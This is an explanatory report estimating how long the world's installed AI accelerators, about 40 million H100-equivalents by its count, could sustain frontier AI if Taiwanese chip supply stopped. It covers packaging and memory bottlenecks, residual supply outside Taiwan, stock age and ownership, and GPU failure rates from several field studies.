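# How long installed AI chips could sustain frontier AI if Taiwanese supply stopped

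## Taiwan's part in AI chip supply and what a cutoff would stop

Companies that develop artificial intelligence depend on processors made mostly in Taiwan. The most important factories belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to order for designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A war, a blockade or a very large earthquake could stop shipments, leaving AI developers to work mainly with the processors already in data centers. How much they could do with those processors depends on how many there are, how fast they fail, how many more the developers could take over from other uses, how quickly better algorithms let the same hardware do more, and how much growth the cutoff prevented.

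### Accelerators, stock and inflow

An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip. Today's AI programs spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator can do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, connect many thousands of accelerators and run them as one machine.

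Part of that capacity goes to training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. Labs also use a lot of computing power on experiments, testing ideas in many smaller training runs before committing to a large one. Training and experiments together make up a lab's R&D compute. The rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model, mostly to serve users. The same accelerator can often do any of these jobs.

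Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e) rather than the chip. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. The installed stock is the combined computing power, in H100e, of all accelerators operating in data centers at a given date. The inflow is the computing power of the new accelerators that owners add in a year.

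A cutoff would stop most of the supply of new AI chips but leave installed chips in place, so no model or user would be affected on the first day. Labs would lose the rapid growth in computing power they have come to rely on. A January 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that pace, about 70 percent of the computing power running at the end of a year is less than a year old. Judging the effect of a cutoff therefore requires considering both the chips already installed and the new supply that would be lost.

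This scenario assumes that Taiwanese shipments stop but that data centers outside Taiwan, their power supply and the networks between them stay intact. A war that also damaged this infrastructure would be worse and is outside the scenario. A short cutoff lasts up to six months, a medium cutoff six months to two years, and a protracted cutoff more than two years.

### The gas and helium scare of 2026

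In 2026, conflict in the Middle East put Taiwan's supplies of liquefied natural gas and helium in doubt, though the episode fell well short of a chip cutoff. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas, and chip factories use helium to cool wafers during production. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, managers said that the company bought helium from several regions and held a safety stock, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas through at least May. They expected some chemicals and gases to cost more, but no near-term disruption.

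Chip output does not seem to have fallen. TSMC reported in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue was 12 percent above the previous quarter's and that its rate of factory use had risen. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $46.7 billion, above the company's forecast, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the October call. Revenue is an imperfect guide to output because prices also change, but factory use would probably not have risen during a shortage of gas or helium. The scare is still weak evidence about a blockade, because TSMC had reserves and ships could still reach the island. A blockade would stop the ships, and the reserves would run down.

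### One accelerator, from wafer to data center

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of the circuit onto a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Blackwell dies need a 4-nanometer process (the number labels a generation of manufacturing technology), and very few companies can run processes that advanced. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, and that the world made about 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025. Nearly all of TSMC's share comes from Taiwan. The exception is its first fab in Arizona, whose present output would equal roughly 8 to 11 percent of that world total. That leaves Taiwan with about four fifths of the world's advanced logic production. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States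 make most of the advanced logic that TSMC doesn't.

The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is a stack of memory chips on a base die that manages the connection to the processor. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as the H200 from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and Micron, which is American. Taiwan therefore matters less for memory than for any other stage, but it still has a role. Micron makes much of its memory there, and TSMC listed HBM base dies among the products of its 3-nanometer lines. Without Taiwan, Korean factories could keep making older kinds of HBM, but some newer stacks would lack base dies.

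Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the memory stacks into one component. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. AI developers therefore cannot use a finished die without this step. Nearly all of this packaging happens in Taiwan, where TSMC does the work and is also locating much of its expansion. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* describes three further plants on a site in southern Taiwan where two are already in mass production. The alternatives to TSMC are Samsung, the American packaging company Amkor, and Intel, whose competing method is called EMIB-T.

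Manufacturers still have to build packaged accelerators into servers, with ordinary processors, circuit boards, cooling and power supplies, and then mount the servers in racks. Taiwanese companies dominate this work, but they do part of it abroad, including in Mexico and Texas, so the island's own share is hard to measure precisely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, the successor to Blackwell, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and that AMD's rival system, Helios, relies on Taiwanese packagers and on server makers such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Assembly would be easier to move than chipmaking because it needs skilled labor and parts but no fab.

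Data centers outside Taiwan also depend on it for some of the parts around the accelerators. TSMC makes many of the chips in the switches that connect thousands of accelerators, and it has begun producing a component that uses light to move data between machines. Several companies design the ordinary processors in AI servers, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that almost all of them are TSMC customers. Power supplies and the small chips that regulate voltage also come partly from Taiwanese firms. A cutoff would therefore indirectly affect chips already installed, because the owner of a failed switch or power supply might have to wait for a replacement or take one from another machine.

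### Packaging and memory set the limit

Packaging and memory limited the number of AI accelerators made in 2025 more than logic dies did, although the logic die is the hardest part to make. In March 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI compared what the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had consumed in 2025 with world production. The four took over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and over 90 percent of HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Phones, personal computers and network equipment used most of the remaining logic. A designer short of logic could therefore outbid a phone maker for wafers, but one short of packaging or memory had almost nobody to outbid except other AI companies.

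Epoch AI modeled these figures, inferring chip volumes from company revenues and taking packaging capacity from analysts' reports because TSMC does not publish it. Still, the gap between 12 and 90 percent is far too wide for errors in these estimates to explain.

Packaging limited AI chip supply more than memory did in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became the tighter constraint as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have since sold nearly everything they can produce, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and the supply of logic chips to tighten as newer accelerators move to 3-nanometer processes that phones also use. Packaging was still scarce in July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that tight capacity was limiting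 his customers' growth and that he welcomed Intel's packaging method as an alternative. Chief executives rarely welcome competitors, which suggests that the shortage is real.

A cutoff would make packaging the tightest of these constraints. Korea would still make memory and Arizona would still make logic chips, but almost no capacity would remain to package them together. HBM, the scarcest part in 2026, could pile up unused.

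### What could continue without Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site is the obvious alternative to Taiwanese supply. TSMC has raised its planned investment there to $265 billion and broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first fab makes chips in volume. It has run a 4-nanometer process since late 2024. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) says that TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025, but that equipment was due to go in only from the last quarter of 2026. TSMC now aims to start 3-nanometer production there in the third quarter of 2027. The third fab should receive its equipment in September 2027 and reach volume production by the end of the decade.

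The first fab's output is less certain. Construction Owners, a trade outlet, estimates 24,000 wafers a month, and NetNewsLedger's *TSMC Arizona Positions Phoenix as Semiconductor Hub* gives 30,000. TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" a month on its own page about the site. The two estimates equal about 290,000 to 360,000 wafers a year.

Twelve percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025 comes to about 400,000. If this fab had made nothing but accelerator logic, it could have supplied 70 to 90 percent of the logic that went into the four designers' accelerators that year. But it also makes other chips. Apple expects more than 100 million from it in 2026, and AMD has validated server processors there. A government facing a cutoff could order the fab to put accelerators first. The fab already makes Blackwell dies, but it could not make Rubin dies because they need the 3-nanometer process,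 which it lacks.

James (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still goes to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early construction of its own Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June it signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact*). A month later, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor in advance for more American capacity (Hsiao, 2026, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*). Because this capacity still has to be built, it would help little in a cutoff that began in early 2027, and a good deal more in one that began in 2030.

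Samsung and Intel have their own fabs, but they cannot make chips directly from a design meant for TSMC. The designer has to redesign the chip for another process, make test versions and wait for acceptable yields. Wei estimated that it takes about five years to go from choosing a manufacturer to volume production. He has an interest in making it sound hard, and part of that time goes on building capacity that Samsung and Intel partly have. Even so, chips redesigned for either company are unlikely to add much supply within a medium cutoff. There is no slack elsewhere either, as TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the October call.

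The packaging lines at Intel, Samsung and Amkor are the more promising option. They could join a Blackwell die from Arizona to Korean memory without changing the die, though this would still require a new package design and months of testing.

### Low, middle and high values for residual supply

Residual supply is the share of the chip inflow before the cutoff that would continue without Taiwan. Nobody publishes this figure, so it can only be estimated roughly from the information above.

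In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by a little over 55 percent a year, and in July Wei said the true rate was higher. With growth of 55 to 100 percent over 2025, accelerators would be using 620,000 to 800,000 logic wafers a year by late 2026. CoWoS supply for 2025's chips was about 600,000 packaging wafers, or 50,000 a month, and the same growth would raise it to between 78,000 and 100,000 a month.

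If Taiwanese supply stopped, packaging would limit the production of new AI chips more than logic or memory would, at least for chips like the B300 that use an older kind of HBM. If accelerators got half of the first Arizona fab's output, that alone would cover about 18 to 29 percent of the logic required in late 2026. The table shows how much packaging companies outside Taiwan would have to provide to maintain a given share of the inflow of chips.

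| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual supply, as a share of late-2026 inflow | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Packaging needed outside Taiwan, wafers a month | 1,600–2,000 | 3,900–5,000 | 11,600–15,000 |
| Logic needed, wafers a year | 12,000–16,000 | 31,000–40,000 | 93,000–120,000 |
| Logic needed, as a share of the first Arizona fab's output | 4–5% | 10–12% | 29–37% |

The high value would require Intel, Samsung and Amkor together to package about as much as TSMC did at the end of 2023, when its CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. This is conceivable, since TSMC more than doubled that capacity during 2024, but TSMC was using its own method and had experienced staff and nearby suppliers. Its rivals would be expanding in an emergency, without some of the Taiwanese materials they normally use. The middle value assumes that they convert existing lines within the first year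 and run them at modest volume. The low value assumes little beyond pilot production. It fits a short cutoff, which would probably end before a new package had passed its tests.

All three may be somewhat too high. A wafer of 4-nanometer Blackwell dies yields less computing power than a wafer of Rubin dies, so Blackwell's share of H100e is smaller than its share of wafers. The Arizona fab also relies on engineers and suppliers in Taiwan and has never had to run without them. The table leaves out the accelerators that Chinese factories would keep making for Huawei and others, because American labs do not buy them.

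In a long cutoff, production outside Taiwan could meet a larger share of the need. When TSMC (2022) announced its second Arizona fab, it expected the first two there to make over 600,000 wafers a year when complete. Half of that would meet 38 to 48 percent of the late-2026 need for logic, provided that American packaging had grown to match. TSMC also plans a 3-nanometer fab in Japan for 2028 and has sent a team to look at sites in Texas. However, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Taiwanese investment in the United States is unlikely to make a meaningful difference soon, given shortages of labor and water. A share of 20 to 30 percent in the third year seems a fair guess, though much would depend on how far the Arizona packaging plants had progressed before shipments stopped.

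### Chips already on their way

Accelerators take months to make, so some would keep arriving after a cutoff began. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping. How many accelerators would still arrive depends on the kind of cutoff. If an earthquake stopped the fabs but left the packaging plants and ports working, accelerators could keep leaving Taiwan for up to four months. If a blockade closed the ports, both finished and unfinished accelerators would be stuck on the island.

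In a blockade, the only usable inventory would be goods already outside Taiwan: chips in transit, in server factories in Mexico or Texas, or in crates at data centers waiting for power connections. TSMC tries to keep this inventory small. Wei told analysts in July that his staff check the progress of customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure chips do not sit in inventory. If the goods abroad amount to eight weeks of deliveries, they would provide a one-time addition of about 15 percent of a year's inflow. Four weeks would add 8 percent and twelve weeks 23 percent. In a short cutoff, this inventory would add far more chips than Arizona production could.

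The same delays also hold up deliveries to the labs when supply resumes. A fab that restarts with empty lines needs about 16 weeks before the first new accelerators ship, and a packaging plant with finished dies and memory in stock needs about 8. A three-month stop at the fabs would therefore cause a three-month gap in deliveries, starting well after the stop began. A blockade of the same length would cut deliveries within weeks, but the shortage could end more quickly if the half-finished chips on the island survived.

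## Counting the accelerators already installed

No public register lists the accelerators running in the world's data centers. The chips' owners rarely publish how many they have, and chip designers usually report sales in dollars. The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the number of chips from those dollar figures. It counts chips sold, so working out how many are installed also requires estimating how long a chip waits between delivery and first use.

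### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers accelerators from the largest designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the biggest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware and divides it among chip models, using what managers tell investors. It then divides each model's share by its estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

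Dividing Nvidia's chip revenue by the average price per chip gives a rough count of the chips sold in a single year. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing hardware between February 2024 and January 2025. About 80 percent of such revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from the H100 and H200, the main chips of the Hopper generation. Applying that share to the $102.3 billion, at an average price of about $28,200, gives 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI calculates each quarter separately and gets about 2.7 million for calendar 2024. The rough count is higher partly because it ignores the first sales of Blackwell chips and includes a little software revenue.

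Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed that the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is within 3 percent of Huang's, but its Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low. Because a Blackwell chip is much faster than a Hopper chip, Epoch AI may slightly understate the total computing power of Nvidia's chips.

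The evidence for other designers is weaker. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the researchers start from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. They estimate the price of TPUs from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. They rely mainly on one disclosure about the Trainium2 chip for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei.

Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence ranges for many of these estimates. Most span a factor of about two, so the true number could be roughly 1.5 times higher or lower than the central estimate. Nvidia's ranges are narrower. For the third quarter of 2024, the estimate is 790,000 Hopper chips, with a range of 680,000 to 930,000. Errors in the estimates for different designers should partly cancel out, making the world total more reliable than the estimates for most individual designers.

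### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Google's TPUv7 has a peak 8-bit speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses speeds for "dense" operations, which exclude the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros. For chips that cannot compute in 8 bits, it uses the 16-bit speed.

The other values below come from dividing Epoch AI's H100e estimates by its chip counts.

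| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (made for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |

Counting chips alone would be misleading because their computing power varies widely. In early 2024, most of Google's new TPUs were v5e chips, each with a fifth of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 2.5 each. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the world total at roughly 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025. These had a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e. The two totals happen to match because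 slower chips from Google and Amazon offset Nvidia's faster new ones.

### The stock at the end of 2026

Not all of those 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, which still has to build and ship the machines before a data center can install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore gives two estimates of how many were running at the end of December. If chips take one quarter on average to go from sale to operation, the total is about 16 million H100e, which is everything sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million.

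Recent sales growth gives an estimate of the count at the end of 2026. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter. Designers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would sell about 5, 6, 8 and 10 million in the four quarters of 2026. Cumulative sales would reach 39 million by the end of September and just under 50 million by the end of December.

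A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. In November, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If this refers to all chips sold to date, the total rose from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to about 42 million a year later. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in that data.

With a one-quarter delay, about 40 million H100e would be operating at the end of 2026. This is the baseline for a cutoff that begins in January 2027. The table shows the count for other delays.

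| Average delay from sale to operation | Operating, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Operating, end of 2026 (million H100e) | Sold but not yet operating, end of 2026 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| One month | 19 | 46 | 4 |
| One quarter | 16 | 40 | 10 |
| Two quarters | 12 | 31 | 19 |

A one-quarter delay changes the count by 20 percent because so much of the stock is new. In an industry that grew 5 percent a year, the same delay would change the count by about 1 percent. Allowing for errors in the sales estimates as well, the true stock is probably between 30 and 50 million H100e.

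An error in the installation delay would matter less after the first few months of a cutoff. A longer delay means fewer chips in operation on the first day but more waiting for installation, and data centers could keep switching those on. Some of the waiting chips might be inaccessible, because a server maker in Taiwan can hold chips that Nvidia has already recorded as sold. The waiting chips also include most of the goods in transit described earlier, so adding both to an estimate would count many chips twice. Installing eight weeks of deliveries at the late-2026 rate, about 6 million H100e, would raise the operating stock from 40 million to about 46 million.

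If the installed stock rose from 16 to 40 million H100e during 2026, data centers put about 24 million into operation that year. Sales grew through the year and reached an annual rate of about 40 million H100e in the last quarter, which happens to equal the installed stock. The middle value for residual supply, 5 percent of this late-2026 inflow, would add about 2 million H100e a year, or 5 percent of the stock.

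### Growth of about threefold a year

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing capacity of the stock of AI chips had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which matches the seven-month doubling time reported that January. Capacity tripled in 2025 and then grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year measured.

The slowdown is mostly the fading effect of 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold. Sales have grown more slowly since then, and the growth rate of the total stock has gradually fallen toward that of sales. Epoch AI also sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in volume. For a cutoff in 2027, 2.6-fold is the better estimate of the growth that would be lost, and threefold is a reasonable high value.

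### Why the stock is young

Fast growth keeps the average age of the stock low. Suppose the stock's total computing power triples every year and nobody retires any chips. A year ago it was one third of its present size, so two thirds of today's computing power is less than a year old. Two years ago it was one ninth, so one ninth of today's computing power is more than two years old. In general, the share older than *a* years is 3^(−*a*).

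Adding up these shares over all ages gives the mean age:

∫₀^∞ 3^(−*a*) d*a* = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

The same formula works for other growth rates.

| | Threefold growth | 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year old | 67% | 62% |
| More than two years old | 11% | 15% |
| More than three years old | 4% | 6% |
| Median age | 8 months | 9 months |
| Mean age | 11 months | 13 months |

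Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but this makes little difference. Even if owners had scrapped every accelerator more than three years old, the stock would be 4 to 6 percent smaller.

The installed AI chips would be about one year old on average when a cutoff began. With almost no new chips arriving, their average age would rise by nearly one year per year. After about a year and a half, it would reach two and a half years, the average for a fleet of constant size in which a company replaces a fifth of its machines every year and keeps each for five years. Any wave of failures from old age would therefore come late, although new accelerators also fail for other reasons.

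These ages are weighted by computing power, so a fast new chip counts for more than a slow old one. Without that weighting, the average chip is older. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that also held for the average chip sold, threefold annual growth in computing power would imply that the number of chips grew only about 1.9-fold a year and that the average chip was about 19 months old. The chips most likely to wear out first during a cutoff would therefore be numerous but provide little of the computing power.

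### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

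Companies don't always use the chips they own. All of the five except Meta rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In a cutoff, a few cloud companies would therefore decide which customers kept access to chips as their contracts ran out.

### Where the chips are

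Most of the stock is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found about 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. That study covered only large systems with public data, so the customs-based estimates probably represent the whole stock better.

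Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total in Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, half the share in the customs estimate. Much of the gap arises because the ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world total.

Applying the customs shares to the baseline gives about 29 million H100e in the United States and 4 million in China. Frontier labs outside China could not count on the chips in China, so the stock that matters to them is closer to 36 million H100e.

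The largest data centers are also American. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements.

| Data center | Owner | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.11 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1.02 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 0.82 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.77 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 0.64 |

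Together these five sites hold about 4.4 million H100e, or 11 percent of the baseline, and the largest holds less than 3 percent. The rest is in other large sites or hundreds of smaller ones. New Carlisle draws the most power but ranks third in computing capacity, because many of its chips are Trainium2s, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

Data center power capacity provides a rough check on the sales figures. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment. The four largest in the table average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate all 96 would hold about 16 million H100e. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked had 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the 96 sites have the same share, the world total would be about 37 million H100e, close to the baseline. The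 true total is probably somewhat lower, since smaller sites tend to have older chips. The 44 percent also probably depends on the sales data, so only the 16 million estimate is independent of those data.

Developers have planned much larger sites. Since August 2024, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If a cutoff began in January 2027, the companies could finish the buildings but could fill them only by moving chips from elsewhere.

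### What the H100e leaves out

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory. Epoch AI counts both the H100 and the H200 as one H100e, although the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. Memory capacity matters most in inference, because a model processing a long conversation keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in the accelerator's memory. When these no longer fit, the operator has to move some of them to slower memory elsewhere in the server, as the research firm SemiAnalysis describes in its tests of AI agents. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reach the processor, also matters.

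H100e also leaves out interconnect, which matters because the accelerators running a large model have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks that link 72 of them closely enough to work almost as one machine. A larger number of older chips with slower links could have the same H100e total but run a large model much more slowly.

These omissions make old chips look better than they are for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's index of inference performance includes memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both figures cover all chips sold to date, 78 percent of the capacity for agents is less than a year old, compared with 62 percent of the computing power. Companies that serve agents would then lose much more growth in a cutoff than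 the H100e figures suggest.

Accelerators also usually run programs below their peak speed. They wait for data, for each other and for repairs, and engineers need time to learn to use a new chip well. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Owners could use some of that idle time in a shortage. The gap between peak and achieved speed is probably wider for some designers' chips than for others, and Epoch AI warns that Huawei's rated speeds may not reflect real performance.

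Finally, Epoch AI does not track AI chips from smaller designers or Nvidia's gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and it treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data center chip, as zero. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, when Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was about $39 billion. Including the missing chips would therefore raise the estimated stock, but probably by less than the uncertainty about installation delays.

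## How long installed chips keep working

The attrition rate, λ, is the share of installed computing power that owners lose each year because chips break permanently. No large operator publishes its rate. Operators and researchers do publish a few records of how long individual GPUs lasted, along with counts of errors and interrupted jobs, which far exceed the number of chips that break permanently. These suggest an attrition rate of a few percent a year while chips are young. Nobody has good data yet on how the current kinds of chip behave after four or five years.

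### Interrupted jobs, repairs and dead chips

When part of a GPU's memory fails, the GPU can often contain the error. The program using the faulty memory stops, and engineers restart it on the same GPU. A worse fault may require a reset so that the GPU can substitute a spare row of memory cells for the defective one. After eight such substitutions in one bank of memory, the operator has to replace the GPU, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a field study of a South Korean training cluster. Memory faults shrink the stock of working GPUs only when a GPU has to be replaced and nobody can repair it.

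In a large training run, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange results, so when one stops they all stop, and engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. Many of these stops are not caused by broken hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) breaks down the maintenance tickets for more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Software accounted for 46 percent of the tickets, hardware for 41 percent, and the building or its environment for 13 percent.

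Estimates of the share of failures that a simple restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites 23 percent across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs.

### The 9 percent figure from Llama 3

The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, inferred an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. The calculation is:

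220 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.09

The arithmetic is right, but it gives interruptions per GPU, not the share of GPUs that died. A GPU that stopped the run twice counts twice, and one that worked again after a reset still counts as a failure. If a restart alone fixed 23 to 73 percent of these failures, as in the two studies above, the rate would fall to between 2.5 and 7 percent. That range would still include GPUs that needed only a reset or a repair.

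The count could also omit some dead GPUs, such as any that failed in tests before joining the run, and 54 days is too short to show wear. Nine percent is still useful as a high estimate of attrition among young chips, but it isn't a measurement.

### Errors on Delta and at IBM

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Over 855 days, its 848 A40s and A100s, from the Nvidia generation before the H100, logged 63,253 errors, or one for every 67 hours that a server ran. Most came from a few bad chips. The most common error, a memory fault that the GPU failed to contain, made up 61 percent of the total, but only four GPUs had it, and one of them produced 99 percent of the cases.

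Few of Delta's GPUs seem to have died. Six had uncorrectable memory errors and four failed to substitute spare memory rows, and the researchers think staff probably replaced these GPUs. Six to ten replacements in 855 days would be a rate of 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year. The true rate is probably higher, because parts other than memory also fail and these GPUs were busy only about half the time. Delta's 320 H100s had fewer errors, but they were new and mostly idle.

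The average Delta server was available 99.5 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs and found that it would need 5 percent extra GPUs as spares if each recovery took 5 minutes, and 20 percent extra if each took 40 minutes. The 20 percent figure looks too high, because even if every GPU had a 1 percent chance of failing each hour and took 40 minutes to recover, only about five of the 800 would be out of service at any moment.

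Existing systems hold less than that in reserve. The Korean cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63, or 5 percent. Google's Ironwood system (the TPUv7) has 9,216 chips and can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each, with 1,024 chips, or 11 percent, left over (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Spares are working chips that can run less urgent jobs until they are needed, so an estimate of the stock should include them.

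*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM figure that 2 to 5 percent of servers have a hardware failure each month, or 24 to 60 failures a year for every 100 servers. If each server held eight accelerators and every failure destroyed one, 3 to 7.5 percent of accelerators would be lost each year. The real loss must be lower, because servers also fail when disks, network cards and power supplies break, and technicians can fix many of these faults.

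### Blackwell chips and TPUs in the field

Public data on Blackwell chips are scarce. Lablup's study covers 504 B200s over 55 days in late 2025, or 76 GPU-years of use. It lists 17 failures, most often in the links between GPUs. At that rate, 100 GPUs would have about 22 failures a year.

Lablup describes only one GPU that the operators had to replace, which would mean a replacement rate of about 1.3 percent a year. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7 percent, and the study may not mention every replacement. In under two months, the GPU had replaced 254 rows of its memory with spares, at an increasing rate, without logging any of the error codes that operators watch for. Its server then stopped detecting it. Counts based on error logs can therefore miss permanent losses as well as overstate them.

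Some servers in the cluster slowed down without failing. Three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times a server was out of the main training run. Operators used several suspect servers for small jobs that needed only one machine. An H100e count would include these servers at full value, although they were no longer much use for frontier training.

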